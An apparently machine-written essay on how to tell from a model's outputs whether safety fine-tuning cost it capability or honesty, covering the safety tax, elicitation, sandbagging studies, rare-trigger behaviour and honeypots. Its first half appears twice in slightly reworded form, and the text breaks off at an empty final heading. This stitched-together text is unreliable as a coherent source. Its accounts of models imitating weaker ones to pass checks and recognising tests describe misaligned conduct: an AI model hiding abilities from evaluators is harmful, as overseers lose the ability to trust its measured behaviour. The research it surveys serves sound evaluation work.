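# Detecting loss of capability or honesty from a model's outputs after safety fine-tuning

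## What it means to say that safety training impaired a model

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to refuse harmful requests and follow norms of conduct. Developers apply it after the model has learned language and many facts from a large body of text. Some researchers and users say that it worsens the model's reasoning, reduces its knowledge or makes its answers less truthful. These claims are hard to check, largely because most people who make them can see only the text that the model returns.

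Suppose a company tests its model on a set of mathematics questions before and after safety fine-tuning, and the score falls from 80% to 77%. Users also complain that the chatbot has become evasive. It used to state the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and now it recommends asking a pharmacist. This evidence isn't enough to conclude that safety training made the model worse at mathematics or less honest, though it may have done both. Judging either claim starts with knowing what the company did to the model between the two tests.

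### The training stages

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. The result, a base model, contains a lot of knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate good responses to example requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model, directly raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

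Recent recipes often add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its successor, describes the same order. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from any stage.

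Whether these methods train safety depends on the data. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety dataset as a set of harmful questions paired with refusals. In a preference stage, the equivalent is a pair that ranks a refusal of a harmful request above a compliant response. If the pairs instead favor fuller or clearer answers, the same algorithm trains helpfulness rather than safety, though people often call both "alignment".

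A stage of fine-tuning can make a model less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the rate fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in the branch meant for ordinary chat. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised the rate again, both in that branch and in the one meant for long reasoning. Someone who found that a skill was lost during DPO and attributed the loss to "safety training" would be blaming a stage that made the model less safe by this measure.

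Safety data are also only one part of a general mix, at least in recipes whose contents are public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse Olmo 3's recipe, lists about 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. Of the SFT examples, 10,957 come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset, and 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations. Such a recipe produces no separate checkpoints from just before and just after safety training, because the model trains on refusals alongside algebra, logic puzzles and chat. The 80% and 77% in the example come from a clean before-and-after comparison, which is more common in research papers than in industry.

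### Change, loss and cause

Someone who says that safety training impaired a model is making three claims: that the model's behaviour changed, that it lost an ability or a disposition such as readiness to tell the truth, and that safety fine-tuning was the cause.

Change concerns only outputs, so in principle outputs can establish it. But a model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can score differently on two runs of the same test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that uncertainty and the choice of prompt can move a score by as much as the gap people want to interpret. It cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

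To say that a model has lost a capability is to make a claim about its underlying ability, which its outputs may not reveal. The chatbot that recommends a pharmacist instead of giving a dose may know the dose as well as it ever did, although a user who needed the number is worse off. To say that safety training caused the loss is to claim that the score would have stayed at 80% if the company had run the same further training without the safety data. The company may never have trained that model. An update to a commercial product can also include a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a new filter, and either could lower a score.

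Researchers sometimes merge the three by definition. Write J for a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

max(0, J before safety training − J after it),

which in the example is 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03, and they say that this definition "directly attributes" the loss to safety alignment. Where nothing except the safety stage lies between the two checkpoints, that is defensible. But J is a test score, and a lower score need not mean a lesser ability. The max is awkward too. If safety training did nothing at all, chance would still push some measured scores down and others up; the falls would count as tax, the rises would count as zero, and the average tax would come out positive.

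*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as fine-tuning on safety data that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. That definition leaves no room for an experiment in which scores hold steady. It seems better to reserve the term for a fall in reasoning or task scores caused by safety fine-tuning, and to require separate evidence that the fine-tuning caused it. "Alignment tax" is an older and broader term, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

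Huang and colleagues' experiment comes close to the invented example and illustrates how much "cause" can leave open. They began with s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers and that scored 91.6% on MATH500, a mathematics test. Training it on 1,000 safety examples from SafeChain, in which long reasoning precedes the refusal, lowered the score to 87.4%. Training it instead on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, lowered the score to 48.8%.

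The extra training clearly lowered the scores, but it is much less clear which feature of the training was responsible. The two training sets, SafeChain and DirectRefusal, differ both in the length of their reasoning and in how much they reduce harmful answers. Huang and colleagues found that the share of harmful questions drawing a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and to 0.8% with DirectRefusal. A further training run on harmless questions, with reasoning as short as DirectRefusal's, would help separate the effect of refusing from the effect of brevity.

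*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for the stages after pre-training, instead describes removing the safety data from the SFT mix and retraining. Most skills other than safety stayed roughly the same. I see no contradiction between the two results, because training on a thousand refusals alone at the end differs from including similar data in a broad mix.

### What might have been lost

Capability is what a model can do under good conditions, and performance is what it does in a given test. A model that can solve an equation when it writes out its working, but gets it wrong when it must reply with a single number, has the capability but performs badly on the second test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this distinction, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, with one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but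 fails out of anxiety. The paper adds that people who study language models almost always question whether good scores show capability but accept bad scores as evidence that it is missing. A claim that safety training impaired a model rests on a bad score, so it matters whether the model failed despite having the capability.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker understands that another person can be mistaken. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format but still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A tester would therefore want to know how the 77% model performs under elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, repeated attempts or further training. Both checkpoints would need the same effort, or the comparison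 would favour whichever got more.

Honesty is a disposition rather than a skill. A model is honest when what it states matches what it believes, so far as it can be said to have beliefs, and accurate when what it states matches the facts. A model that sincerely gives a wrong figure for the poverty rate is honest but inaccurate. If it believed the wrong figure and stated the right one to mislead its reader, it would be dishonest, and accurate only by luck.

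## What it means to say that safety training impaired a model

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and follow norms of conduct. Developers apply it after the model has learned language and many facts from a large body of text. Some researchers and users say that, as a side effect, it weakens the model's reasoning, reduces its knowledge or makes its answers less truthful. These claims are hard to check, largely because most people who make them can see only the model's outputs.

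In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company tests its model on a set of mathematics questions before and after safety fine-tuning, and the score falls from 80% to 77%. Users also complain that the chatbot has become evasive. They say it used to state the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller but now recommends a pharmacist. The lower score and the complaints are not enough to show that safety training made the model worse at mathematics and less honest, though many readers would conclude that it did, and they may be right. The reasons start with what the company did to the model between the two tests.

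### The training stages

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model has learned a lot from this text but tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example requests with good responses and train it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model, and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

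Recent recipes often add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the model's successor, describes the same order. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from any stage.

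Whether these methods train a model for safety depends on the data. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a safety dataset as harmful questions paired with refusals. In a preference stage, the equivalent is a pair of responses to a harmful request in which the refusal is preferred to the response that complies. If the pairs instead reward fuller or clearer answers, the same algorithm trains helpfulness rather than safety, though people often call both "alignment".

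Different stages of post-training can change a model's safety in opposite directions. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the rate fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after SFT in the branch meant for ordinary chat. DPO then raised the rate again, both in that branch and in the one meant for long reasoning. If a skill was weaker after DPO than before it, blaming "safety training" would be misleading, because DPO made the model less safe by this measure.

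Safety data are also only one part of a general training mix, at least in recipes whose contents are public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse Olmo 3's recipe, lists about 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. CoCoNot, a safety set, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples; WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations, supplies 302,406. Because the model trains on refusals together with algebra, logic puzzles and chat, there is no pair of checkpoints from just before and just after safety training. Such pairs, like the one in the example, are easier to find in research papers than in products.

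### Change, loss and cause

The claim that safety training impaired a model has three parts: the model's behaviour changed, it lost an ability or a disposition (such as honesty), and safety fine-tuning caused the loss.

A claim that a model has changed is only about its outputs, so in principle outputs can establish it. Doing so still takes some work, because a model usually picks its words somewhat randomly and can score differently on two runs of the same test. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that uncertainty and the choice of prompt can move a score by as much as the gap people want to interpret. They cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

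Losing a capability means a change in what the model can do, which its outputs alone may not reveal. The chatbot that recommends a pharmacist instead of giving a dose may still contain the information, even though a user who needed the number is worse off. Showing that safety training caused a drop in score also requires knowing whether the score would have stayed at 80% if the company had run the same further training without the safety data, and a model trained that way may not exist. An update to a commercial product can also bring a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a new filter, either of which could lower a score.

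Researchers sometimes merge all this by definition. Write J for a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

max(0, J before safety training − J after it),

which in the example is 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03, and they say that this definition "directly attributes" the loss to safety alignment. Where nothing except the safety stage lies between the two checkpoints, that is defensible. But J is a test score, and a lower score need not mean a lesser ability. The max is awkward too. If safety training did nothing at all, chance would still push some measured scores down and others up; the falls would count as tax, the rises would count as zero, and the average tax would come out positive.

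*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as fine-tuning on safety data that "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. On that wording, an experiment in which scores hold steady would fall outside the definition rather than count as evidence against the tax. It seems better to reserve the term for a fall in reasoning or task scores caused by safety fine-tuning, and to require separate evidence that the fine-tuning caused it. "Alignment tax" is the older and broader term, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

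An experiment by Huang and colleagues resembles the invented example and illustrates how much remains unspecified when we say that safety training "caused" a loss of capability. They began with s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers and that scored 91.6% on MATH500, a mathematics test. They then trained it on 1,000 safety examples. The score fell to 87.4% with examples from SafeChain, in which long reasoning precedes the refusal, and to 48.8% with examples from DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal.

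The extra training almost certainly lowered the scores, but it is much less clear which feature of the training was responsible. The two training sets differ both in the length of their reasoning and in how well they reduce harmful answers. The model answered 60.4% of harmful questions harmfully before the extra training, compared with 30.8% after training on SafeChain and 0.8% after training on DirectRefusal. Separating the effect of refusing from the effect of brevity would require another training run on harmless questions, with reasoning as short as DirectRefusal's.

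*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the stages after pre-training, tested the reverse by removing the safety data from the SFT mix and retraining. Most skills stayed roughly the same, apart from safety itself. The two results need not conflict, because training on a thousand refusals alone at the end differs from including similar data in a broad mix.

### What a model might lose

A model's capability is what it can do under good conditions, while its performance is what it does in a given test. A model that solves an equation when it writes out its working, but gets it wrong when it must reply with a single number, has the capability but performs badly on the second test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this distinction, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, with one student who passes by cheating without knowing the material and another who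 knows it but fails out of anxiety. The paper adds that people who study language models use the distinction almost exclusively to doubt good scores, and take bad ones at face value. A claim that safety training impaired a model rests on a bad score, so here it matters more to check whether the model failed despite having the capability.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker understands that another person can be mistaken. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format and still show this understanding in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A tester would therefore want to know how the 77% model performs under elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, repeated attempts or further training. Both checkpoints would need the same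 effort, or the comparison would favour whichever got more.

Honesty is a disposition rather than a skill. A model is honest when what it states matches what it believes, so far as we can ascribe beliefs to it, and accurate when what it states matches the facts. A model that sincerely gives a wrong figure for the poverty rate is therefore honest but inaccurate, while one that believes a wrong figure and happens to state the right one when trying to mislead is accurate but dishonest.

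In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy, using only a model's text. They first raise a fact in a setting that gives the model a reason to state something false. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, and they measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the truth. Whether consistent answers amount to belief is open to argument, as they acknowledge. Still, the two measures diverged. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%).

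Ren and colleagues record evasive replies separately from lies, and their honesty score is one minus the share of lies. By this standard, the chatbot that now recommends a pharmacist is not lying. A model that used to state falsehoods under pressure and learned to evade instead would even score as more honest, so evasiveness and dishonesty need different tests.

A model is faithful to a source if it reports what the source says, or says openly where it departs from it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a program extracting information from clinical notes should preserve the symptoms a patient reported, even where they conflict with medical knowledge. Faithfulness can conflict with accuracy. A summary that corrects a false claim in an article without saying so is more accurate about the world but misreports the article.

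Zahraei and colleagues measure how much more faithfully a model summarizes documents that agree with its beliefs than documents that contradict them. To test whether safety data caused this gap, they put one base model through the same SFT and DPO twice, with and without the safety data. After DPO, the gap was 21.8 percentage points with the safety data and 20.2 without it. On safety-related topics alone, removing the data improved faithfulness by 7.5 points. The safety data therefore made the model less faithful on those topics, but most of the overall gap had other causes. The term "alignment training" in the paper's subtitle covers much more than safety fine-tuning.

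### Who can see what

How much of this anyone can test depends on their access to the model.

| Access | What a tester can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | The public, regulators, most outside evaluators |
| Token probabilities | See how probable each possible next token was | The developer; others where the developer allows it |
| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model further on chosen data | The developer; others where the developer allows it |
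| Weights and activations | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |

These levels are usually called black-box (text only), white-box (full access) and grey-box (anything in between), though usage varies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) classes fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classes it as grey-box unless the tester can also write the training objective. The names matter less than what each level lets a tester do. Token probabilities let a tester estimate a model's performance directly instead of sampling many replies, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss.

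*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the access each party typically has after an incident. The model's owner has full access. A business that deploys someone else's model has its own logs and system prompts, so it can check whether the instructions changed, but it lacks the weights. An outside regulator has only inputs and outputs. These limits make closed models harder to investigate than open-weight ones, which anyone can download, run, fine-tune or inspect, as RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) notes.

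Professional evaluators of closed models get somewhat better access than the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company gave several organizations direct access to its models' written reasoning, partly so they could spot sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). But Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get text-only access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

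Detecting impairment also depends on which versions of the model an evaluator can access. Someone who has all the weights of the final model, but nothing else, has no record of what it scored before safety fine-tuning, while someone who can only read replies, but from both the earlier checkpoint and the final model, can run the mathematics test on both. Charnock and colleagues accordingly list earlier checkpoints under black-box access, along with "helpful-only" models, versions without harmlessness training. A helpful-only model can come closer than an earlier checkpoint to providing the comparison that a causal claim requires, if the developer changed nothing else.

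Developers sometimes share such versions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside assessors received early checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking. SecureBio, which assesses models before release, asks for snapshots without safety fine-tuning. It wants to find out what a model could do if somebody got around the safeguards, but comparing such a snapshot with the safety-trained model could also help find an ability that safety training had weakened. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outside tests of intermediate checkpoints should be standard practice, and points out that they need no access to the training data. Once a developer withdraws the old version of a released chatbot, its users can compare the new version only with old replies that somebody saved.

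## What visible outputs can prove and what they cannot

### Why loss and withholding can look alike

Even a tester who can question a model from both before and after safety fine-tuning cannot tell from the answers alone whether the model has lost an ability or is withholding it. Suppose the newer version makes more mistakes in mathematics. It may have lost some of its mathematical ability, or it may still have all of it and be giving the same answers that a less able model would give. A judge who sees only the answers must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so must be wrong in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because a model that withholds its ability could match the less able model's answers to those too.

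Outputs can show that an ability is present much more easily than they can show that it is absent. A model that can't do algebra won't keep solving new algebra problems, except by luck. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish the least a model can do, but not the most. They give an example in which a low score greatly understated a model's ability. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. When another project ran the same model with new scaffolding (software that organizes a model's work), the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

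Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalises the asymmetry by describing each system in terms of the inputs it can tell apart. A model that can't tell a valid proof from a subtly flawed one has to give both the same mark, but a model that can tell them apart may do the same and so pass for the weaker model. Mahran proves that no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. The proof shows that such an imitation exists, but not that the stronger model could work out how to produce it. However, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that models trained to imitate a weaker one did so closely enough to get past text-only checks, although a password brought back their better performance.

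Withholding can also go undetected in a much cruder form, when a model behaves differently only under a rare condition that a tester may never trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that text-only tests can't reliably estimate how such a model will behave in use if they are expected to trigger the condition at most a few times. If each of m independent tests has a chance ε of triggering it, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − ε)^m. A thousand tests have a 37% chance of missing a condition that arises once in 1,000 prompts, and a 90% chance of missing one that arises once in 10,000.

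*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model's values. It explicitly assumes that some possible explanations of the model's behaviour agree on everything tested but disagree elsewhere. This is plausible for language models, but a tester who has good reason to set some of those explanations aside may still be able to choose among the rest.

### How failures still count as evidence

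Strictly speaking, no exam proves that a student doesn't know algebra either, but a teacher who has watched the student fail in several different ways can be fairly confident. The rule for combining such evidence is

odds of loss after the failures = odds before × (probability of the failures if the ability is lost ÷ their probability if it is only hidden).

*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only when it is more likely under one than the other.

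Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that the model has lost an ability and that an awkward prompt is hiding it. Suppose also that each new way of asking has a 30% chance of bringing out a hidden ability. Five failures in a row would then have a probability of about 0.17 if the ability is hidden and 1 if it is lost, so the odds would move from even to about 6 to 1 in favour of loss. Ten failures would make them about 35 to 1. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and ten rewordings that all demand a one-word answer provide little more evidence than one. Repeated failures also can't distinguish a lost ability from a perfect imitation of a weaker model, since failure is certain in both cases.

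How much this matters depends on how likely the model was to fake weakness in the first place. Safety fine-tuning rewards refusing harmful requests, and it is hard to see why that would lead a model to fake weakness at algebra. Faking is easier to imagine in dangerous subjects. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could accidentally train a model to hide its abilities, for instance by training away its open refusals but not its less obvious failures. So repeated failure seems to me much better evidence of lost capability in school mathematics than in, say, virology.

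Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a capability is missing when each new attempt removes an obstacle that could have explained the earlier failures. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two examples from psychology. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they do know something about gravity. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity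 for language.

Developers infer from a model's failures that it lacks an ability when they argue that it is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) says they should document how they tried to elicit the ability and have independent reviewers examine that work, along with transcripts of individual runs. It also counts further training on successful examples as evidence that the elicitation was adequate. Developers could still miss an ability if their examples were poor or if the training failed to carry over to new tasks. A claim that safety training destroyed an ability needs the same inference, but a before-and-after score alone involves no elicitation.

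*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't say how the tester elicited the capability. It cites work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on certain tasks. A tester who keeps the prompt, scoring program and length limit the same can still show that the newer version does worse under those conditions, even without knowing why.

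Testing whether the newer version is less capable may require prompting the two versions differently. Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that identical conditions can handicap one model more than another, so a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best. For example, after safety training, a model that used to show its working unprompted might do so only when explicitly asked.

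### What "trying" could mean for a model

Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea from the philosophy of action to explain what it means for a model to have an ability that it doesn't show. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which the model's output is reliably a success, across many instances of the task, when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

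Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether a model is "trying" in this sense by checking how its answers change. The model doesn't need intentions or effort to pass. If it answers 57 to 23 + 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gets the sum right, but it fails this test. Success can therefore mislead too, especially if the model memorized the answers during training. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability, but a safer standard would be repeated success on questions the model hasn't seen.

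To measure an ability, Harding and Sharadin would discard the outputs in which the model wasn't trying and look at its success on the rest. A comparison of two versions should use only the questions that both tried, because the newer version may have refused mostly hard ones. Suppose the company's test had 1,000 questions, of which the older version answered 800 (80%) correctly and the newer one 770. If the newer version refused 40 questions, it succeeded on 770 of the 960 it tried, or 80.2%, which seems to show no loss. But if the older version got only 10 of those 40 right, it scored 790 out of the other 960, or 82.3%, and there is still a gap to explain.

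Harding and Sharadin think that RLHF mostly affects how often a model tries a task, and that for most capabilities it doesn't change whether the model succeeds when it tries. They note that RLHF involves few parameter updates compared with earlier training, that its usual algorithms penalize large departures from the original model, and that hostile prompts or a little more fine-tuning can bring harmful behaviour back. These are good reasons to think that a model that refuses to write hate speech could still write it, but weaker reasons to think that its mathematical ability is intact, since RLHF could disturb a skill without anybody intending it. Safety training may change a model's outputs while leaving its internal representations largely alone, but according to Ulurmak and Kurban this is still a hypothesis about particular models.

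Harding and Sharadin's account also helps interpret Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which training on short refusals nearly halved a model's mathematics score. The model may have tried to solve the problems just as often but reasoned less. On this account, it lost the ability only if no prompt or allowance for longer reasoning would have restored its success rate.

A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly that nothing could make it try. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it can no longer do the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest, as a possible fix, requiring that the model have some real probability of doing what leads to success. They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular product. If a filter blocks every correct answer, the model keeps the general ability, but the product's users get no benefit from it. The chatbot that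 sends people to a pharmacist may be in a similar position.

Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test would also miss some kinds of withholding. A model that always added one to the correct sum would answer 58, then 59 when one of the numbers changed from 23 to 24, and the test would classify it as trying and failing. Anyone who noticed the pattern would realize that the model can add, but a model that imitated failure more carefully would leave no pattern. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour doesn't always show which explanation of an output is best, and that testers may have to look inside the model.

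### Rival explanations for a lower score

Most lower scores have more ordinary explanations than a perfect imitator. A model can fail a question because of an unlucky random choice of words, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore looks for stable patterns across groups of similar questions rather than basing a diagnosis on a single failure.

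*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes three ways a model can fail at a task it is competent to do. First, the test may require a skill irrelevant to the competence being tested. For example, models often do worse when asked which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to the two sentences. Second, the model may have too little room to reason before answering. Third, one internal process may interfere with another. Small networks that had learned a general method for a type of arithmetic still made mistakes because of answers they had memorized earlier. Safety training could plausibly cause any of these problems.

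A tester with access to token probabilities can get around some of them. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) even suggests identifying a model's competence with those probabilities and its performance with its replies to prompts. Someone who sees only text has to look for patterns like these:

| Explanation for the lower score | Visible result that would favour it over the others |
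|---|---|
| Ability lost | Failures continue through every change of prompt, format and reasoning length, and extend to other tasks that need the same skill |
| Ability withheld | Correct answers return when the apparent purpose of the test changes but the questions stay the same, or a multiple-choice score falls well below chance |
| Refusal | Replies decline or redirect, and scores hold steady on questions that both versions try |
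| Changed format or length | A human reader finds correct answers in replies that the scoring program marked wrong |
| Less reasoning effort | Errors cluster in problems with many steps, and the score recovers when the tester asks for longer reasoning |
| Serving fault (a problem in the systems that run the model) | The same version scores differently on different days or servers, and recovers without a change of model |

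A model needs some knowledge of the right answers to score reliably below chance. On questions with four options, guessing should get about 25%, so a model that reliably gets 5% must have some information about which option is correct. Changes of format are also easy to confirm from outputs. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because the scoring didn't handle a superficial change in how the model laid out its code.

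Loss of capability is the hardest explanation to confirm. The evidence for it is mostly that the other explanations have failed, and a model that thoroughly withheld a capability it still had would produce the same pattern of outputs. Several explanations can also be true at once, since a model might refuse some questions and reason less on the rest.

Whole transcripts give a tester more information than scores do. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that, in some domains, models' reasoning and tool use contained information about their capability, but their messages did not. Outsiders who receive only the final message would miss this information.

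### When a false statement is a lie

Honesty is even harder to judge from outputs than capability. Solving new algebra problems is strong evidence that a model can do algebra, but making true statements is only weak evidence that it is honest, because it may have had no reason to lie. False statements don't settle the question either. Suppose the chatbot now tells users that it has no information about painkiller doses, although it does. It could be lying, or sincerely mistaken about what it knows. It could be playing a receptionist who doesn't discuss medicines, because the system prompt gave it that role. Or it could be giving a stock reply that training rewarded after medical questions, regardless of what the model knew.

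The main visible sign of a lie is a contradiction between the model's answers in different settings, which the MASK benchmark looks for. If the chatbot denies knowing the dose but corrects the figure in a nurse's worksheet, its denial was false and lack of knowledge can't explain it, but it still might not be a lie. Models can contradict themselves because they choose words at random, two questions differ slightly in meaning, or longer reasoning corrects an earlier mistake. They may also have no settled view to conceal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer moral questions from several incompatible perspectives, so a model that defends euthanasia in one conversation and condemns it in another need not be lying.

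Testers can narrow down the explanations for a falsehood by adapting Harding and Sharadin's method and varying whether the falsehood would serve any purpose. If the chatbot denies knowing the dose in 18 of 20 conversations where its instructions reward keeping users away from the subject, and in 2 of 20 otherwise, random variation is unlikely to explain the difference. A stock denial learned in training would tend to appear whether or not it served a purpose, and a role the chatbot was playing should disappear when the tester removes the instruction that set it up. A pattern that survives these checks is fairly strong evidence of dishonesty.

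No comparable pattern would show that a model is honest. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about "honeypots", tests that give a model a chance to misbehave apparently unobserved. A honeypot can reveal a problem if the model behaves badly, but good behaviour isn't robust evidence that there is none, since the model may have recognized the test. Similarly, a rise in purposeful contradictions after safety fine-tuning could support the claim that a model became less honest, but finding no rise would be weaker evidence against it.

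### What a model says about its own inner states

A tester can check some of a model's claims about itself. The tester can check a claim that the model can't solve a problem by trying other prompts, and a claim that a hint didn't influence its answer by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changes. Most of the evidence comes from these checks rather than from the claims. Mahran argues that a model's self-report can't reveal a distinction that the model doesn't draw, and that the self-report of a model trying to conceal something adds nothing to ordinary testing. Asking a chatbot whether its last update made it worse is therefore not a good way to find out.

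A model's statements about its feelings are harder to check for honesty because there is no outside fact to compare them with. If a model said it enjoyed poetry before safety training and says afterward that it has no feelings, its outputs show that its self-description changed, but not whether it became more or less honest.

If a model said it enjoyed something before safety training and denies it afterward, neither statement is reliable evidence of what it feels. The older version had learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe enjoying things, and might have said the same whether or not it enjoyed anything. Developers may have trained the newer version to deny it. The change therefore doesn't show that safety training taught the model to hide its feelings, because that conclusion assumes the older statement was sincere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*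 warns that outputs can seem intentional or knowledgeable even when the mechanisms behind them don't support the interpretation we would give to a person's words. This applies to a model's denials as well as its claims.

Consistency helps a little when checking a model's claims about ordinary facts, but it is almost useless for checking what the model says about its feelings. A model that gives the same answer about its feelings in every setting might be reporting something stable, or might have learned to repeat a set answer. If its answer changes with what the user seems to want to hear, the change is a reason to distrust both versions, but it doesn't show which one is true.

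## Statistical tests for whether a model changed and whether it got worse

Someone who has answers from an older and a newer version of a model can test whether the newer one writes differently and whether it gets fewer questions right. These questions need different tests because, although a drop in accuracy means the outputs have changed, outputs can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same.

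### Testing whether the outputs changed

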